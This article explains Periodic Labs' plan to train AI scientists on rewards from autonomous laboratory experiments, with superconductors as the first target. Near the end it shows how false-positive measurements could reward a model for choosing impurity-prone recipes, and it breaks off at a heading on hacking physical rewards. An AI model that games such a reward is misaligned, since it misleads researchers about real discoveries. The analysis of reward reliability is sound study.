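# Liam Fedus's plan for AI scientists and autonomous laboratories

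## What Fedus wants to build, and why superconductors come first

Liam Fedus is a machine-learning researcher who helped create ChatGPT and later led OpenAI's post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable product. In 2025 he and the physicist Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded Periodic Labs, a company that builds AI scientists and autonomous laboratories for them to work in. An AI scientist here means an AI system that forms hypotheses, plans and runs experiments, and revises those hypotheses based on the results. In an autonomous laboratory, software directs machines that make and measure samples with little human handling. The company's best-known target is a new superconductor, a material that carries electric current with no resistance.

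When the company launched on 30 September 2025, Fedus wrote: "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient." He argued that an idea becomes knowledge only once it proves consistent with reality, according to the statement quoted in Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an "AI scientist"*. In a post reproduced in Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'*, he said autonomous laboratories would supply large amounts of data that exist nowhere else, including negative results from valid experiments. Most important to him, they would give AI scientists "the tools to act". A language model that has read every chemistry paper can still only guess how an untried compound will behave until somebody makes and measures it. Fedus wants the model to choose what to make, see the measurement and choose again.

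The founders explained the plan at length in October 2025 in *Building an AI Physicist* (Midha, Fedus and Cubuk, 2025), a conversation with Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture firm that led their first funding round. All three speakers had an interest in making the plan sound good. The transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality* shows which founder made each claim.

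### From particle detectors to Periodic Labs

Fedus began in physics. As a student at MIT, he worked on a dark-matter detector, where the team had to infer a particle's direction and energy from raw readings. He came to see that as a machine-learning problem and encountered it again as a graduate student working on particle tracks from CERN, according to *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of a podcast he recorded that autumn. He went to Google as an intern in 2016 and then joined Google Brain, the company's machine-learning research group, where he met Cubuk. He moved to OpenAI in 2022, worked on ChatGPT, took over post-training in October 2024 and left in March 2025.

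Cubuk has a doctorate in applied physics from Harvard and spent eight years at Google, where he ended up leading a group of 22. In Physics Today's *Ekin Dogus Cubuk runs a startup to accelerate physics R&D using AI* (2026), he says he left because theory and simulation are not enough for solid-state physics, and because it had proved difficult to build a laboratory at a big software company. He also wanted physicists and language-model researchers to work together, which they seldom do. Fedus similarly recalls that when he and Cubuk discussed GNoME, Cubuk's crystal-prediction project at Google DeepMind, they noticed that it didn't use language models.

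Investors gave them $300 million in seed funding. SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025) lists a16z, Nvidia, Accel, DST, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt among the investors. Maini's *Periodic Labs* (2026), an analysis for a venture firm's research arm, gives the company's reported valuation in that round as $1.3 billion, including the new money.

The evidence on the next round is patchier. In May 2026 gentic.news' *Periodic Labs Hits $7.5B Valuation, Raises $500M for AI Science* summarised a Forbes report that the company was raising at least $500 million at a valuation of $7.5 billion. On 12 June Maini could not confirm that a round had closed. But Forge's *Periodic Labs IPO*, a page from a marketplace in private shares, dates a $750 million Series A to 3 June, at the same valuation, with an investor named AMP PBC. Forge estimates valuations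 from certificates of incorporation, legal filings that set out a company's classes of shares. It lists 18.0 million Series A shares at $41.61 each, or about $750 million. Such a certificate does not prove that the company received the money, but companies normally file one when a deal is about to close, and Forge includes the sum in the $1.07 billion it counts as raised. So the round very probably closed, although Periodic Labs does not appear to have announced it. Maini attributes the jump in value to early commercial traction and notes that the company had no scientific breakthrough to show, so the price is not evidence that the science works.

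### From human ratings to experiments

Fedus is proposing to change one part of reinforcement learning, a training method he already knew well. A model makes an attempt, a grader gives it a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The model improves at whatever raises the reward, whether or not the designers intended it, so the results depend heavily on the grader.

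For ChatGPT, the grader learned from human preferences. The team began with a model that could only continue a text and trained it on examples of good answers. Then people compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and picked the one they preferred, and the team trained a second network on those choices to serve as the grader. In the usual version of this method, the second network gives each answer a number, *r*, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B rises with the gap *r*(A) − *r*(B). Because the number reflects only what people prefer, a neat calculation scores well even when it contains an error the raters can't spot.

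That matches what Fedus saw. In 机器之心's account, he says that rewards built on preferences captured style, intent and form, but not whether the mathematics, code or facts were right. He told Midha that this was why the early ChatGPT was weak at mathematics. The weakness did not matter much commercially, since the product only had to be useful enough for people to come back.

Answers in mathematics and code can be graded more strictly. Fedus gives the example of 2 plus 2, where the answer is known, so a program can mark the model's reply. For code, the program runs unit tests, which are small checks that the software does what it should, and rewards the model when tests that used to fail now pass. Fedus attributes the success of coding agents to these checkable rewards combined with much longer computation before the model answers. He had a private test question in quantum mechanics that every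 model answered badly until reasoning models arrived. AI models have since advanced much further in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, some with proofs that a computer can check line by line.

Fedus wants to compute rewards for reinforcement learning (RL) from laboratory measurements when a proof checker can't settle the question, such as whether an alloy will crack in the heat. "Nature is our RL environment," he told Midha. He starts with physics because he thinks that its results are easy to verify and come fairly quickly, and that good simulators already exist for many materials. A success would also have buyers in semiconductors, aerospace and energy, which all depend on materials.

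A unit test returns a plain pass or fail. A furnace returns a powder, and somebody has to work out what the powder is. Periodic's first laboratory mixes powders and heats them until they react, and the product may hold the intended crystal, leftover ingredients or something nobody planned. The standard way to find out is X-ray diffraction, which identifies the crystals in a sample from the pattern in which they scatter X-rays. Atoms in a crystal sit in evenly spaced layers. X-rays that bounce off successive layers reinforce one another only at angles that satisfy Bragg's law,

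*nλ* = 2*d* sin *θ*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *d* the distance between layers, *θ* the angle between the beam and the layers, and *n* a whole number. With the common copper X-ray source (*λ* = 0.154 nanometres), layers 0.3 nanometres apart give their first peak at a *θ* of about 15 degrees. A real crystal contains many sets of layers, and together they produce a row of peaks that serves as a fingerprint.

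MIT News explains that a powder's fingerprint is harder to read because its tiny crystals lie in random orientations, so the pattern no longer carries the full three-dimensional structure. Thousands of recorded patterns remain unsolved. Periodic's first model, Periodic Neon, released in mid-September 2026, interprets such patterns. It has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it further on data from its own laboratory. It scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. An AI scientist needs many other skills, but it must also read these patterns correctly, or it will learn from incorrect results.

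### The case for superconductors

Copper wire loses some of the energy it carries as heat, while a superconductor loses none to resistance as long as it stays below its critical temperature. Every superconductor in practical use has to be cooled far below room temperature. Physicists give these temperatures in kelvin, which start at absolute zero (−273 °C), so an ordinary room is at about 295 kelvin. In October 2025 Cubuk gave the highest critical temperature at ambient pressure as about 135 kelvin (−138 °C). Some hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct well above 200 kelvin, but only at pressures above a million atmospheres, which nobody can maintain along a power cable.

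Cubuk's simplest argument for the goal is that the company can judge its progress by whether it has made something that beats that record. Outsiders could also check a claim to have beaten it, which is useful in a field where, as Maini notes, researchers have had to retract some claims of superconductivity near room temperature. The record is less useful for guiding an ordinary week's work, since almost every sample will fall far short of it.

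Cubuk therefore emphasises sub-goals. He compares the target to the early goal of OpenAI and DeepMind, which set out to build artificial general intelligence and had to do many other things first. To find a better superconductor, Periodic must learn to make materials without human labour, to characterise them automatically, and to have a language model run the right simulations correctly. Each of these abilities would be worth having even if Periodic never broke the record. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally well to almost any hard problem in materials science.

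The technical argument is more specific to superconductors. Superconductivity is a phase transition, like water freezing, in which the whole material changes state at a definite temperature. According to Cubuk, that temperature usually depends more on the crystal itself than on defects or on microstructure, the arrangement of grains inside a solid. Simulators handle perfect crystals far better than grains and defects, so a prediction about a superconductor is more likely to hold in a real, imperfect sample. For some other properties, he says, a sample can have the right crystal and still perform poorly because of factors that nobody can yet simulate.

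The argument holds for the critical temperature and only partly for a useful product. How much current a superconductor can carry before it stops superconducting depends heavily on its defects, and the builder of a magnet cares about that at least as much. Cubuk's answer would presumably be that the discovery matters before any product does. A 200-kelvin superconductor, he told Midha, would by itself change how people see the universe, because it would show quantum effects at such high temperatures. (In The Cognitive Revolution's transcript these words stand under Fedus's name in the opening clip and under Cubuk's in the conversation. They are most likely Cubuk's: in the conversation they fall in the middle of a long answer of his, and Fedus then begins his own with "Like Doge said", using Cubuk's nickname.)

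Fedus gives a different sort of reason. He argues that a company that promises an AI scientist in general terms will drift back to papers and textbooks, so it has to carry out the full cycle from hypothesis to measurement in one real field, and can then repeat the process in the next. He doesn't claim to know how much of what a model learns in one field will carry over to another, but calls it a really interesting question. A model trained on superconductors might do well on magnets and badly on the flow of fluids. Maini considers this one of the main business risks, because if little carries over, Periodic will have to build a separate system for each field, at far greater cost.

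### Who pays for it

Midha asked what product would earn Periodic money on the way to its distant goal, as programming tools had for the big AI companies. Fedus's answer was "copilots for engineers and researchers in advanced industries". He named space, defence and semiconductors, where firms spend heavily on materials research and, in his view, have poor software for it. The plan is to begin with one well-defined problem, agree with the customer on how to measure success, and expand from there. He ruled out offering to transform a chip maker's production line on the first day.

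The needs that customers describe can be mundane. One that Cubuk had spoken with that morning spent a lot of time training people to use simulation software, and wanted the simulations automated and their results put into a format that its design tools could read. He thinks such work and the search for superconductors help each other, since a customer's researchers also read the literature, run calculations, try something and learn from it. Maini cites reports from March 2026 that Periodic already had early customers in the semiconductor industry and some revenue. The company has not published its prices.

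Fedus told Midha that "technology and capital are intertwined" and that Periodic will accelerate science most if it is also a great commercial success. Laboratories are expensive, and Maini worries that several years without a clear result would make each new round of funding harder to justify. Revenue would give Periodic more time to produce such a result.

It may also lead the company to work on a different kind of problem. When Cubuk described the applied work, he spoke of how processing changes a material, and gave ductility, toughness and strength as the properties to measure. Those depend strongly on grains and defects, which he hopes to avoid by choosing superconductors. A model could predict critical temperatures very well and still be of limited use to an engineer trying to stop turbine blades from cracking.

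## Does an AI scientist need to learn from its own laboratory?

Most AI companies train their models on existing text and code, but Fedus thinks Periodic also needs to run its own experiments. He thinks training on the physics and chemistry literature and leaving the experiments to customers would fail, partly because scientists leave information out of their papers and partly because reading can't answer a question that nobody has tested.

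### What the literature leaves out

One of Periodic's engineers found that the reported values of a single physical property spanned many orders of magnitude. Fedus argues on The Cognitive Revolution that a model trained on those values can at best reproduce the spread. Suppose, for example, that a compound's electrical resistance is 1 unit after heating in oxygen and 1,000 units after heating in argon. Half the research groups used oxygen, half used argon, and none reported which. A model trained on all their papers could predict only that the resistance is 1 or 1,000, with equal odds, and ten times as many such papers wouldn't improve the prediction. A laboratory that records the gas could learn which resistance each gas produces in two runs.

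Fedus believes that gaps like this are normal. In 机器之心's account of his podcast, he says that a phrase such as "we synthesised this material" leaves out more than a million things that could have varied, and that two groups can do the same experiment and reach different conclusions. Cubuk says the many published values for formation enthalpy, roughly the energy it takes to assemble a crystal's atoms, are so noisy that a model trained on them can't usefully predict the next one. He says much the same about superconductor datasets.

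Failed experiments are also missing from papers. Suppose a chemist tries a recipe at 700, 800 and 900 °C, gets the crystal only at 900, and reports only that temperature. The paper doesn't show whether 800 failed or nobody tried it, so a model can't learn from it where the recipe stops working. Fedus values negative results only when the experiment was sound, since a sloppy failure teaches nothing. Cubuk adds that they depend on context, because a recipe that fails for one group may work for another that does one step differently. A model therefore needs a full record of what the scientists were trying to do and how they did it. Periodic found that record awkward to collect. It tried having its scientists wear GoPro cameras around the laboratory, which they didn't much like, and then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

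PhAI Labs, a research group that published its own plan for AI-driven discovery in September 2026, argues that the gap also includes researchers' decisions, because papers rarely explain why a researcher dropped a hypothesis or which evidence changed the direction of the work (机器之心, *从Chat、Code到Discovery，AI开始学着做科学家*, 2026). PhAI wants to capture those decisions by linking AI models with scientists and existing laboratories.

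How much an AI scientist needs to learn from its own laboratory depends on the field. Fedus points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold could learn from other people's experiments because there was a good public record of protein structures, measured over decades. Fedus thinks materials science has no comparable record.

His remaining reason would apply even if the literature were perfect. Fedus imagines a superintelligent system that has read everything, thrown out the claims that don't fit together and run some simulations. It would have several hypotheses about the world and no way to choose between them. In Bayesian terms, evidence *D* shifts the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

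new odds = old odds × P(*D* | *H*₁) / P(*D* | *H*₂).

If two hypotheses predict everything in the literature equally well, their likelihood ratio is 1, and further reading won't help decide between them. Someone has to make a measurement for which they predict different results. Mathematics is different, since a complete formal proof contains everything a computer needs to check it. 机器之心 paraphrases Fedus as stressing this contrast in October 2026, with the example of whether a new material superconducts at the temperature of liquid nitrogen (about 77 kelvin).

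The formula also shows how a model that reasons better could need fewer experiments. Existing data may already favour one hypothesis over another without anybody having noticed, because working out what a hypothesis predicts can be very hard. A better model would find more of these cases, but it would eventually run out of them.

### Why a better coding model might not be enough

Midha asked the founders why general models wouldn't master physics too, since models have improved predictably as companies added data and computing power. Fedus replied that he doesn't doubt the trend, but that researchers measure it on text much like the training text, and progress there may be a poor guide to performance on a different task.

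He asked Midha to imagine a coding model that learns from unit tests. It gets better at programming, including the programming used to develop it, so its progress speeds up. He says that model still won't cure cancer. It might help a cancer researcher with the analysis, but the knowledge needed for a cure doesn't exist yet, and the model has had no practice on the problem. The example combines two difficulties. Getting the missing knowledge requires experiments, no matter who built the model, but a strong enough model might gain the practice it lacks while working on the problem.

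Cubuk's version of the argument uses power laws. Suppose a model's error falls with the amount of training data, *N*, as

error = *a* × *N*^(−*b*),

where *a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how quickly more data helps. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/*b*) times as much data. With invented values, that is about 10 times as much at *b* = 0.3 and about a million times as much at *b* = 0.05. Cubuk's claim is that a model improves at a decent rate on tasks close to its training data. On more distant tasks it also improves, but *b* can be so small that reaching the goal would take centuries.

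He bases this on earlier research with vision models, some of which he did with Fedus. In a published paper that he didn't name to Midha, he and his colleagues enlarged a training set and tested the models on cases that resembled the training data and cases that didn't. Performance on both improved as a power law with the amount of training data. For the unfamiliar cases, the slope depended on how different they were from the training data, and it could be small enough to be "basically useless".

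It is hard to say how far this applies to current models. Neither founder gave a value of *b* for chemistry. The formula's only input is the amount of data, but reasoning models also improve when they use more computation on each answer. This helped change Cubuk's mind about the field. In late 2025 he told Shayle Kann, host of a Latitude Media podcast, that he used to worry because models work best on cases like their training data, while scientists care almost entirely about other cases. He saw in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, a way to invest in going beyond the training set.

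The scaling argument is also a problem for Periodic, because a superconductor better than any known one lies outside the company's own data too. If models extrapolate as poorly as Cubuk thinks, training them on the laboratory's results won't let them predict a 200-kelvin superconductor from that data alone. Cubuk accepts this, and told Kann he suspects that an undiscovered law, comparable to the laws of thermodynamics, limits how well anyone can predict things far outside their data. He would get around this limit by making many attempts and steering them towards whatever looks most promising at the time. On this account, the discovery comes from the experiments, which training helps the model choose.

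### Using a laboratory and training on its results

This question involves three claims: that science needs experiments, that an AI scientist needs access to a laboratory, and that developers must train the model on the laboratory's results. With access, the model can choose an experiment and receive the results. Training uses those results to adjust the model's parameters. A company with a good general model can accept the first two claims and hire a laboratory. Periodic has a lasting technical advantage over that company only if training matters too.

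Much of what the founders say supports giving the model access to experimental results more than training it on them. Kann asked whether the results would go back into the model as additional training data. Cubuk agreed, but then described a different process, in which the model proposes a recipe, reads the measurements alongside relevant papers and textbooks, and changes the next experiment accordingly. It can do all of this with the results in its context (the material available to it while it works), without changing its parameters.

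*A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) describes Coscientist, a 2023 system that connected language models to liquid-handling robots and carried out chemical synthesis in a closed loop. Coscientist relied on GPT-4, a general model that OpenAI had not trained on the laboratory's results.

A more recent sign comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules by acting. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, that Astra scored 99.9% and used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Astra formed, tried and revised ideas, which is a good part of what an AI scientist has to do. But these games respond at once and follow the same rules every time, whereas a furnace takes hours and may produce a different powder from the same recipe the next day.

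General models seem less capable when the task is to find new materials. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven of them searched for new insulators that conduct heat well, which chip makers need to stack memory on processors without overheating. All seven found candidates that calculations predicted to be stable, from 1.3 per run for GPT-5.6 Luna to 4.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only one candidate, from Sol, had a plausible synthesis route. Fedus would expect this, since textbooks and simulators cover the physics of perfect crystals much better than how to make them. However, the models searched by computation and couldn't try out a recipe, so the result could reflect a lack of training or a lack of access to a laboratory. The benchmark also didn't test GPT-6 Astra.

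Fedus told Midha that many companies would be satisfied with a model that can search their documents, but he thinks a model gains a richer understanding when developers train it on the data, and he cites ChatGPT as evidence. The quantity of data also favours training. Soon after Periodic set up its first small laboratory, scientists and engineers there said they couldn't make sense of everything it produced. A general model would have trouble considering thousands of runs at once, and some skills, such as spotting a faint impurity in a noisy measurement, are probably easier to learn from many examples than from a written description.

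But the AI scientist could rely on a separate model that learns from the laboratory. Both founders expect their language models to use other neural networks as tools, including networks designed to handle the geometry of atoms. A general model from OpenAI or Google could also call a specialised network that had learned from a laboratory's data. The data would still be valuable, and Periodic could sell the tool to whoever had the best general model.

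### Rivals with laboratories

Several competitors have reached similar conclusions. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, noted when introducing the founders' conversation with Midha that their plan closely resembles Radical AI's, both in its complaint about the literature and in its use of experiments as the reward. Radical AI is starting with alloys for hypersonic aircraft, under a contract with the US Air Force. Google DeepMind and Lila Sciences are also building automated laboratories. In the public sector, SLAC (2026), a US national laboratory, announced in October that it would lead an Energy Department project on AI-driven autonomous discovery in catalysis.

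Owning a laboratory may not be enough to hold off such rivals for long. Maini writes that robotic powder synthesis has become cheap and repeatable enough to run in volume, and Cubuk told Kann that robots for mixing powders and liquids have become "quite commoditized". Anyone with enough money can buy these robots, but several years of careful records, including records of failures, would be harder to copy.

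Periodic isn't alone in training on such records. Deep Principle, a Chinese company, has released Hydrogen-1.0, a chemistry and materials model that anyone can download. It learned partly from failed experiments in the company's own laboratory, according to WATTBA's *Chinees bedrijf geeft AI-model voor scheikunde vrij, getraind op eigen labwerk* (2026). CERN has a related plan on a larger scale. Duncombe's *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics* (2026) reports that the proposed model could be as big and flexible as a language model but would learn from physical data. The article calls the project "high-risk, high-gain", which suggests that the value of such training is still uncertain in particle physics too.

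### Periodic Neon

Periodic Neon offers the first public evidence on whether training on the company's data helps. Periodic chose a task that Cubuk had described to Kann as a weak point. Robots could already mix powders and pass them to an instrument, but AI tools had difficulty interpreting the instrument's output. Cubuk expected to improve on that quickly. About a year later, Neon outperformed GPT-6 Astra at reading X-ray diffraction patterns on Periodic's benchmark.

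The headline of 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares 1,300 chips with 100,000, presumably Periodic's computing power with OpenAI's. The comparison probably makes the small company's achievement look more impressive than it is. Cubuk told Midha that Periodic starts from a model that has already been through pre-training, so somebody else likely did much of the computing behind Neon's trillion parameters.

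Laboratory data ought to help AI interpret diffraction patterns. Researchers can simulate the pattern of any known crystal, and many have trained networks on simulations because large collections of measured patterns are rare. Those networks tend to do worse on real samples, where peaks overlap and impurities add extra ones. Periodic can pair its measured patterns with a record of what went into the furnace.

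But besides laboratory data, Neon had the advantage of practice at this particular task, and simulated or published patterns could have provided some of that practice. It may also have adapted to the quirks of Periodic's instruments, an adaptation that would be of little use to a customer with different ones.

A fairer test would use patterns from an outside laboratory. Periodic could compare Neon with a copy of the same base model that had equal training on simulated and published patterns but none on Periodic's data. If Neon did clearly better, that would be good evidence that the laboratory data mattered. Periodic could also give Astra a few hundred of its solved patterns to consult. If Astra then matched Neon, access to the data would be enough for this task, without training on them.

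Even a clear win would cover only one step of the work. Choosing what to put in the furnace next takes chemistry, simulation and judgment about which hypotheses to test. Neon's benchmark doesn't measure that choice, so an AI scientist that reads every pattern correctly could still spend a year on the wrong compounds. Cubuk told Kann that AI was not yet better than people at coming up with hypotheses, and that he was willing to let people supply some of them while the AI did the execution.

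## How simulation, experiment and reward fit together, and whether the reward can be trusted

An AI scientist can't test every compound it proposes, so Periodic uses simulation to discard most of them before laboratory testing. In 机器之心's account of his podcast, Fedus says that a model can combine what it has read with physics simulations to work out which arrangements of atoms might be stable and what properties they might have. The laboratory in Menlo Park then tests the candidates, a step Fedus considers essential, and the team compares the results, including the failures, with the simulations and the published papers.

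### One compound's path through the loop

Suppose the AI scientist is looking for a better superconductor and notices that nobody has reported a particular combination of metals in one family of copper oxides. The compound is hypothetical, but the early steps follow what Periodic has said publicly. According to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, Cubuk wants the model to find the relevant papers, run simulations and theoretical calculations, and then run experiments.

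The simulation estimates whether the crystal would hold together. The standard method, density functional theory (DFT), approximates the quantum mechanics of the electrons and gives the crystal's energy. If the same atoms would have less energy as a mixture of other compounds, the crystal tends to break down into that mixture. The number to look at is

Δ*E* = *E*(candidate) − *E*(best competing mixture),

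and a candidate counts as stable if Δ*E* is zero or negative. Say DFT gives the copper oxide −5.02 electronvolts per atom and the best mixture −5.00. The oxide looks stable by 0.02, but an error of 0.03 in either figure could reverse the verdict.

Next the model needs a recipe that specifies the starting powders, their ratio, the temperature, the heating time and the gas. Cubuk says that a robot about as capable as the coffee-making one at San Francisco airport can mix the powders and put them in a furnace. In the No Priors podcast *AI for Atoms* (April 2026), Fedus described a hybrid laboratory where people still do some of the work, alongside off-the-shelf robots and some reliable autonomous parts. After heating, X-ray diffraction shows which crystals formed, and Periodic Neon can interpret the pattern.

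Most of what follows is an outsider's inference. To test for superconductivity, a laboratory would normally press the powder into a pellet, pass a small current through it, and record the voltage as the pellet cools. The voltage divided by the current gives the resistance. Periodic has said it will judge itself by the critical temperature, but not how it turns a measurement into a reward. The company might give a few points for making the intended crystal and more for a higher critical temperature.

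The training step probably works like reinforcement learning elsewhere. If an attempt scores 0.9 when similar attempts usually score 0.2, training makes the choices behind it more likely, roughly in proportion to the 0.7 difference. A score below 0.2 would make them less likely.

A low score doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have picked a bad compound, or the furnace may have reached only 860 °C when the recipe called for 900 °C. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a review of experiments run by learned systems, that a single reward doesn't distinguish between these failures. They recommend recording both the conditions the software ordered and those the equipment reached. Without that record, training could steer the model away from a good compound because of a faulty heater.

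Laboratory experiments are also slow. A unit test runs almost instantly, while a furnace takes hours, and reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts. Fedus told No Priors that the system can use specialised neural networks "as reward functions", so some of its rewards can come from a network's prediction without an experiment.

### What the model learns before it reaches the furnace

Periodic starts from an existing model and puts it through mid-training, which means continuing its pre-training on new data to add knowledge it lacks. Fedus says the practice began as a way to give chatbots recent facts missing from their original training data. At Periodic, the new data includes low-level descriptions of crystal structures, accounts of how somebody made a material, and results from simulations and experiments.

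Mixing these kinds of data together may not work. A model could learn from a table of coordinates that a crystal is stable, and from a laboratory note that it never forms below 900 °C, without connecting the two facts. Fedus's test is whether adding one dataset improves the model's performance on the others. In April 2026 he told No Priors, without giving figures, that generalisation was "quite good" among systems governed by quantum mechanics, but that modelling those systems accurately did little for fluid dynamics.

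Reinforcement learning comes after that, and Periodic's scientists help decide what it should reward. One physicist read a model's reasoning and said it was all wrong because the model should have reasoned in terms of symmetries. Fedus concluded that the training tasks have to reward the strategies good physicists use.

He describes the finished language model as an "orchestration layer" that reads papers and laboratory data, directs experiments and calls on other networks built to model atoms. Those networks run faster and handle geometry better. Rotating a crystal changes its atoms' coordinates but not its energy, a rule that can be built into these networks but that a language model would have to learn. The language model is better suited to recipes, which chemists write in words. This division of labour lets Periodic use other companies' progress, and Fedus says it spends "zero effort"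 on improving coding models.

### Where simulation helps and where it fails

Simulation is useful because a computer can work through thousands of crystals in the time a furnace takes to make one, and the work needs less and less expert attention. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (August 2026) announced a team of AI agents that carries out one kind of materials simulation from start to finish.

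Cubuk's earlier project, GNoME, took this approach about as far as it could go without a laboratory. The team used a neural network to estimate the energies of candidate crystals, checked the promising ones with DFT, and trained the next version of the network on the results. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million crystals that looked stable compared with everything known before. About 380,000 remained stable once the team had also compared them with one another.

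Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the list and found little that was at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were small variations on known compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also thought that compounds with no demonstrated use should not be called "materials".

For Periodic, the criticism about usefulness is more serious. A list with many uninteresting materials can still save time if it leaves out most of the impossible ones, but stability alone doesn't show whether a material is a superconductor. Physicists have since searched GNoME's thousands of stable hydrides (compounds of hydrogen) for superconductors that would work at ordinary pressure. Their calculations identified 25, with critical temperatures from 4.2 to 23.5 kelvin. A more careful calculation lowered the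 estimate for the best candidate to 17 kelvin, compared with a record of about 135 kelvin at ordinary pressure.

The critical temperature of the copper oxide in the example would be even harder to calculate. Hydrides belong to a class of superconductors that physicists understand well enough to calculate a critical temperature, but copper oxides, which have the highest known critical temperatures at ordinary pressure, are outside that class. Their electrons interact so strongly that standard DFT describes them poorly, and physicists still disagree about why they superconduct at such high temperatures. Cubuk is right that critical temperature is less sensitive to defects than many other properties, but that doesn't help much if nobody can calculate it even for a perfect crystal.

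Even a correct stability calculation can mislead. A strict stability filter would reject some real materials, such as diamond, which lasts at room temperature and pressure despite being slightly less stable than graphite. Other crystals are stable but form too slowly to be practical. The calculations also have systematic errors. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) tried to make materials that had been predicted using DFT. The version of DFT used tends to make chemical bonds too weak, so the computed crystals are slightly too large. For layers 0.3 nanometres apart, a 1% error would shift the first peak by about 0.3 degrees on a standard diffraction plot, which shows 2*θ*. The team had to correct for this before comparing patterns.

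When simulation and experiment conflict, Fedus holds that "the ground truth is the experiment." If the simulation predicts one critical temperature and the laboratory measures another in a correctly identified sample, the measurement should take precedence. The rule is less clear when the crystal doesn't form, because the simulation or the recipe may have been wrong, and it could take many more attempts to tell which.

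### The A-Lab dispute

The rule also assumes that the laboratory correctly identifies what it has made. Scientists have disputed whether the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, did so. Its targets came from stability calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. Language models trained on the literature proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software interpreted the products' diffraction patterns. When a recipe failed, the system used the result to choose another. Cubuk co-wrote the lab's 2023 paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Its original abstract reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

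In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the products and concluded that none was new. They found that the software had fitted many of the diffraction patterns badly. They also found a problem with the predictions. DFT usually assumes that each element has its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in a real sample two similar metals may share the same positions at random. This disordered version is often a known compound, and its diffraction pattern can differ from the predicted one by only a few weak peaks, so it is easy to mistake for a new, ordered compound.

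Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that a person could analyze the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later rechecked the patterns by hand in *Author Correction* (2026) and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. They judged the other four inconclusive and removed them, so the count is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, down from 71%. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the system that made the predictions, not necessarily new to science, and changed "novel materials" to "inorganic materials" in the original paper's title.

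The critics were largely right about novelty. The A-Lab did better than they had suggested at making the materials it set out to make, although this finding comes from a re-analysis by the original team, which other scientists reviewed. Four of the 40 results were doubtful, so if each success had earned a reward, one in ten of those rewards would have lacked good evidence.

The same confusion has come up again with MatterGen, a Microsoft system that generates crystal structures with requested properties. Its developers had a compound made in the laboratory to show that the system worked. Juelsholt (2026) argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that this compound was a known, disordered one already in the training data.

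Autonomous laboratories can now do a wider range of work than the A-Lab did. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a digital copy of a laboratory from photographs, practises there, and then writes its own procedures for the real equipment. After a person approved the plan, the system ran 236 liquid-handling commands and 19 robotic steps to make light-emitting nanocrystals in a 96-well plate. The wells that glowed most strongly were among the most alkaline. The chemistry was familiar, and the main achievement was getting the machines to work together. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that laboratories now run day and night on work ranging from batteries to cancer therapies, with graduate students fixing the robots remotely. The products of such experiments still need to be identified correctly.

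### Why rare successes make errors worse

A test that is usually right can still pass mostly false candidates if real ones are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are real. A test that catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly passes 5% of the other 9,900 will pass 90 real candidates and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the 585 passes are real.

The true rate for superconductors depends on which materials are screened. *Deep Learning Model For Finding New Superconductors*, a post on a chemistry software forum, mentions a screen in which 3% of the materials superconducted. Materials that beat the record would be far rarer. The table applies the same invented test but varies how many candidates are real.

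| Real candidates | Real share of passes after one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 36% | 91% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% |

A second test helps a great deal and adds few measurements, because the laboratory only has to retest the samples that passed. In the 1% case, that is 585 measurements on top of 10,000. But the second test's errors need to be independent of the first's. If an impurity caused the false pass, the same pellet will probably pass again on the same instrument. A fresh sample made from different starting powders would be a better check, and so would a different kind of measurement. For example, superconductors push out magnetic fields, so a magnetic test can catch mistakes that a resistance test misses.

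The errors also affect training. Suppose one family of recipes yields 1% real superconductors, but leaves an impurity that makes 30% of the other samples pass the test falsely. A second family yields 2% real superconductors, and 5% of its other samples pass falsely. About 31% of samples from the first family pass, compared with about 7% from the second, so rewarding a model for passes will train it to choose the first family, even though it produces half as many real superconductors.

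### Is a physical reward hard to hack?

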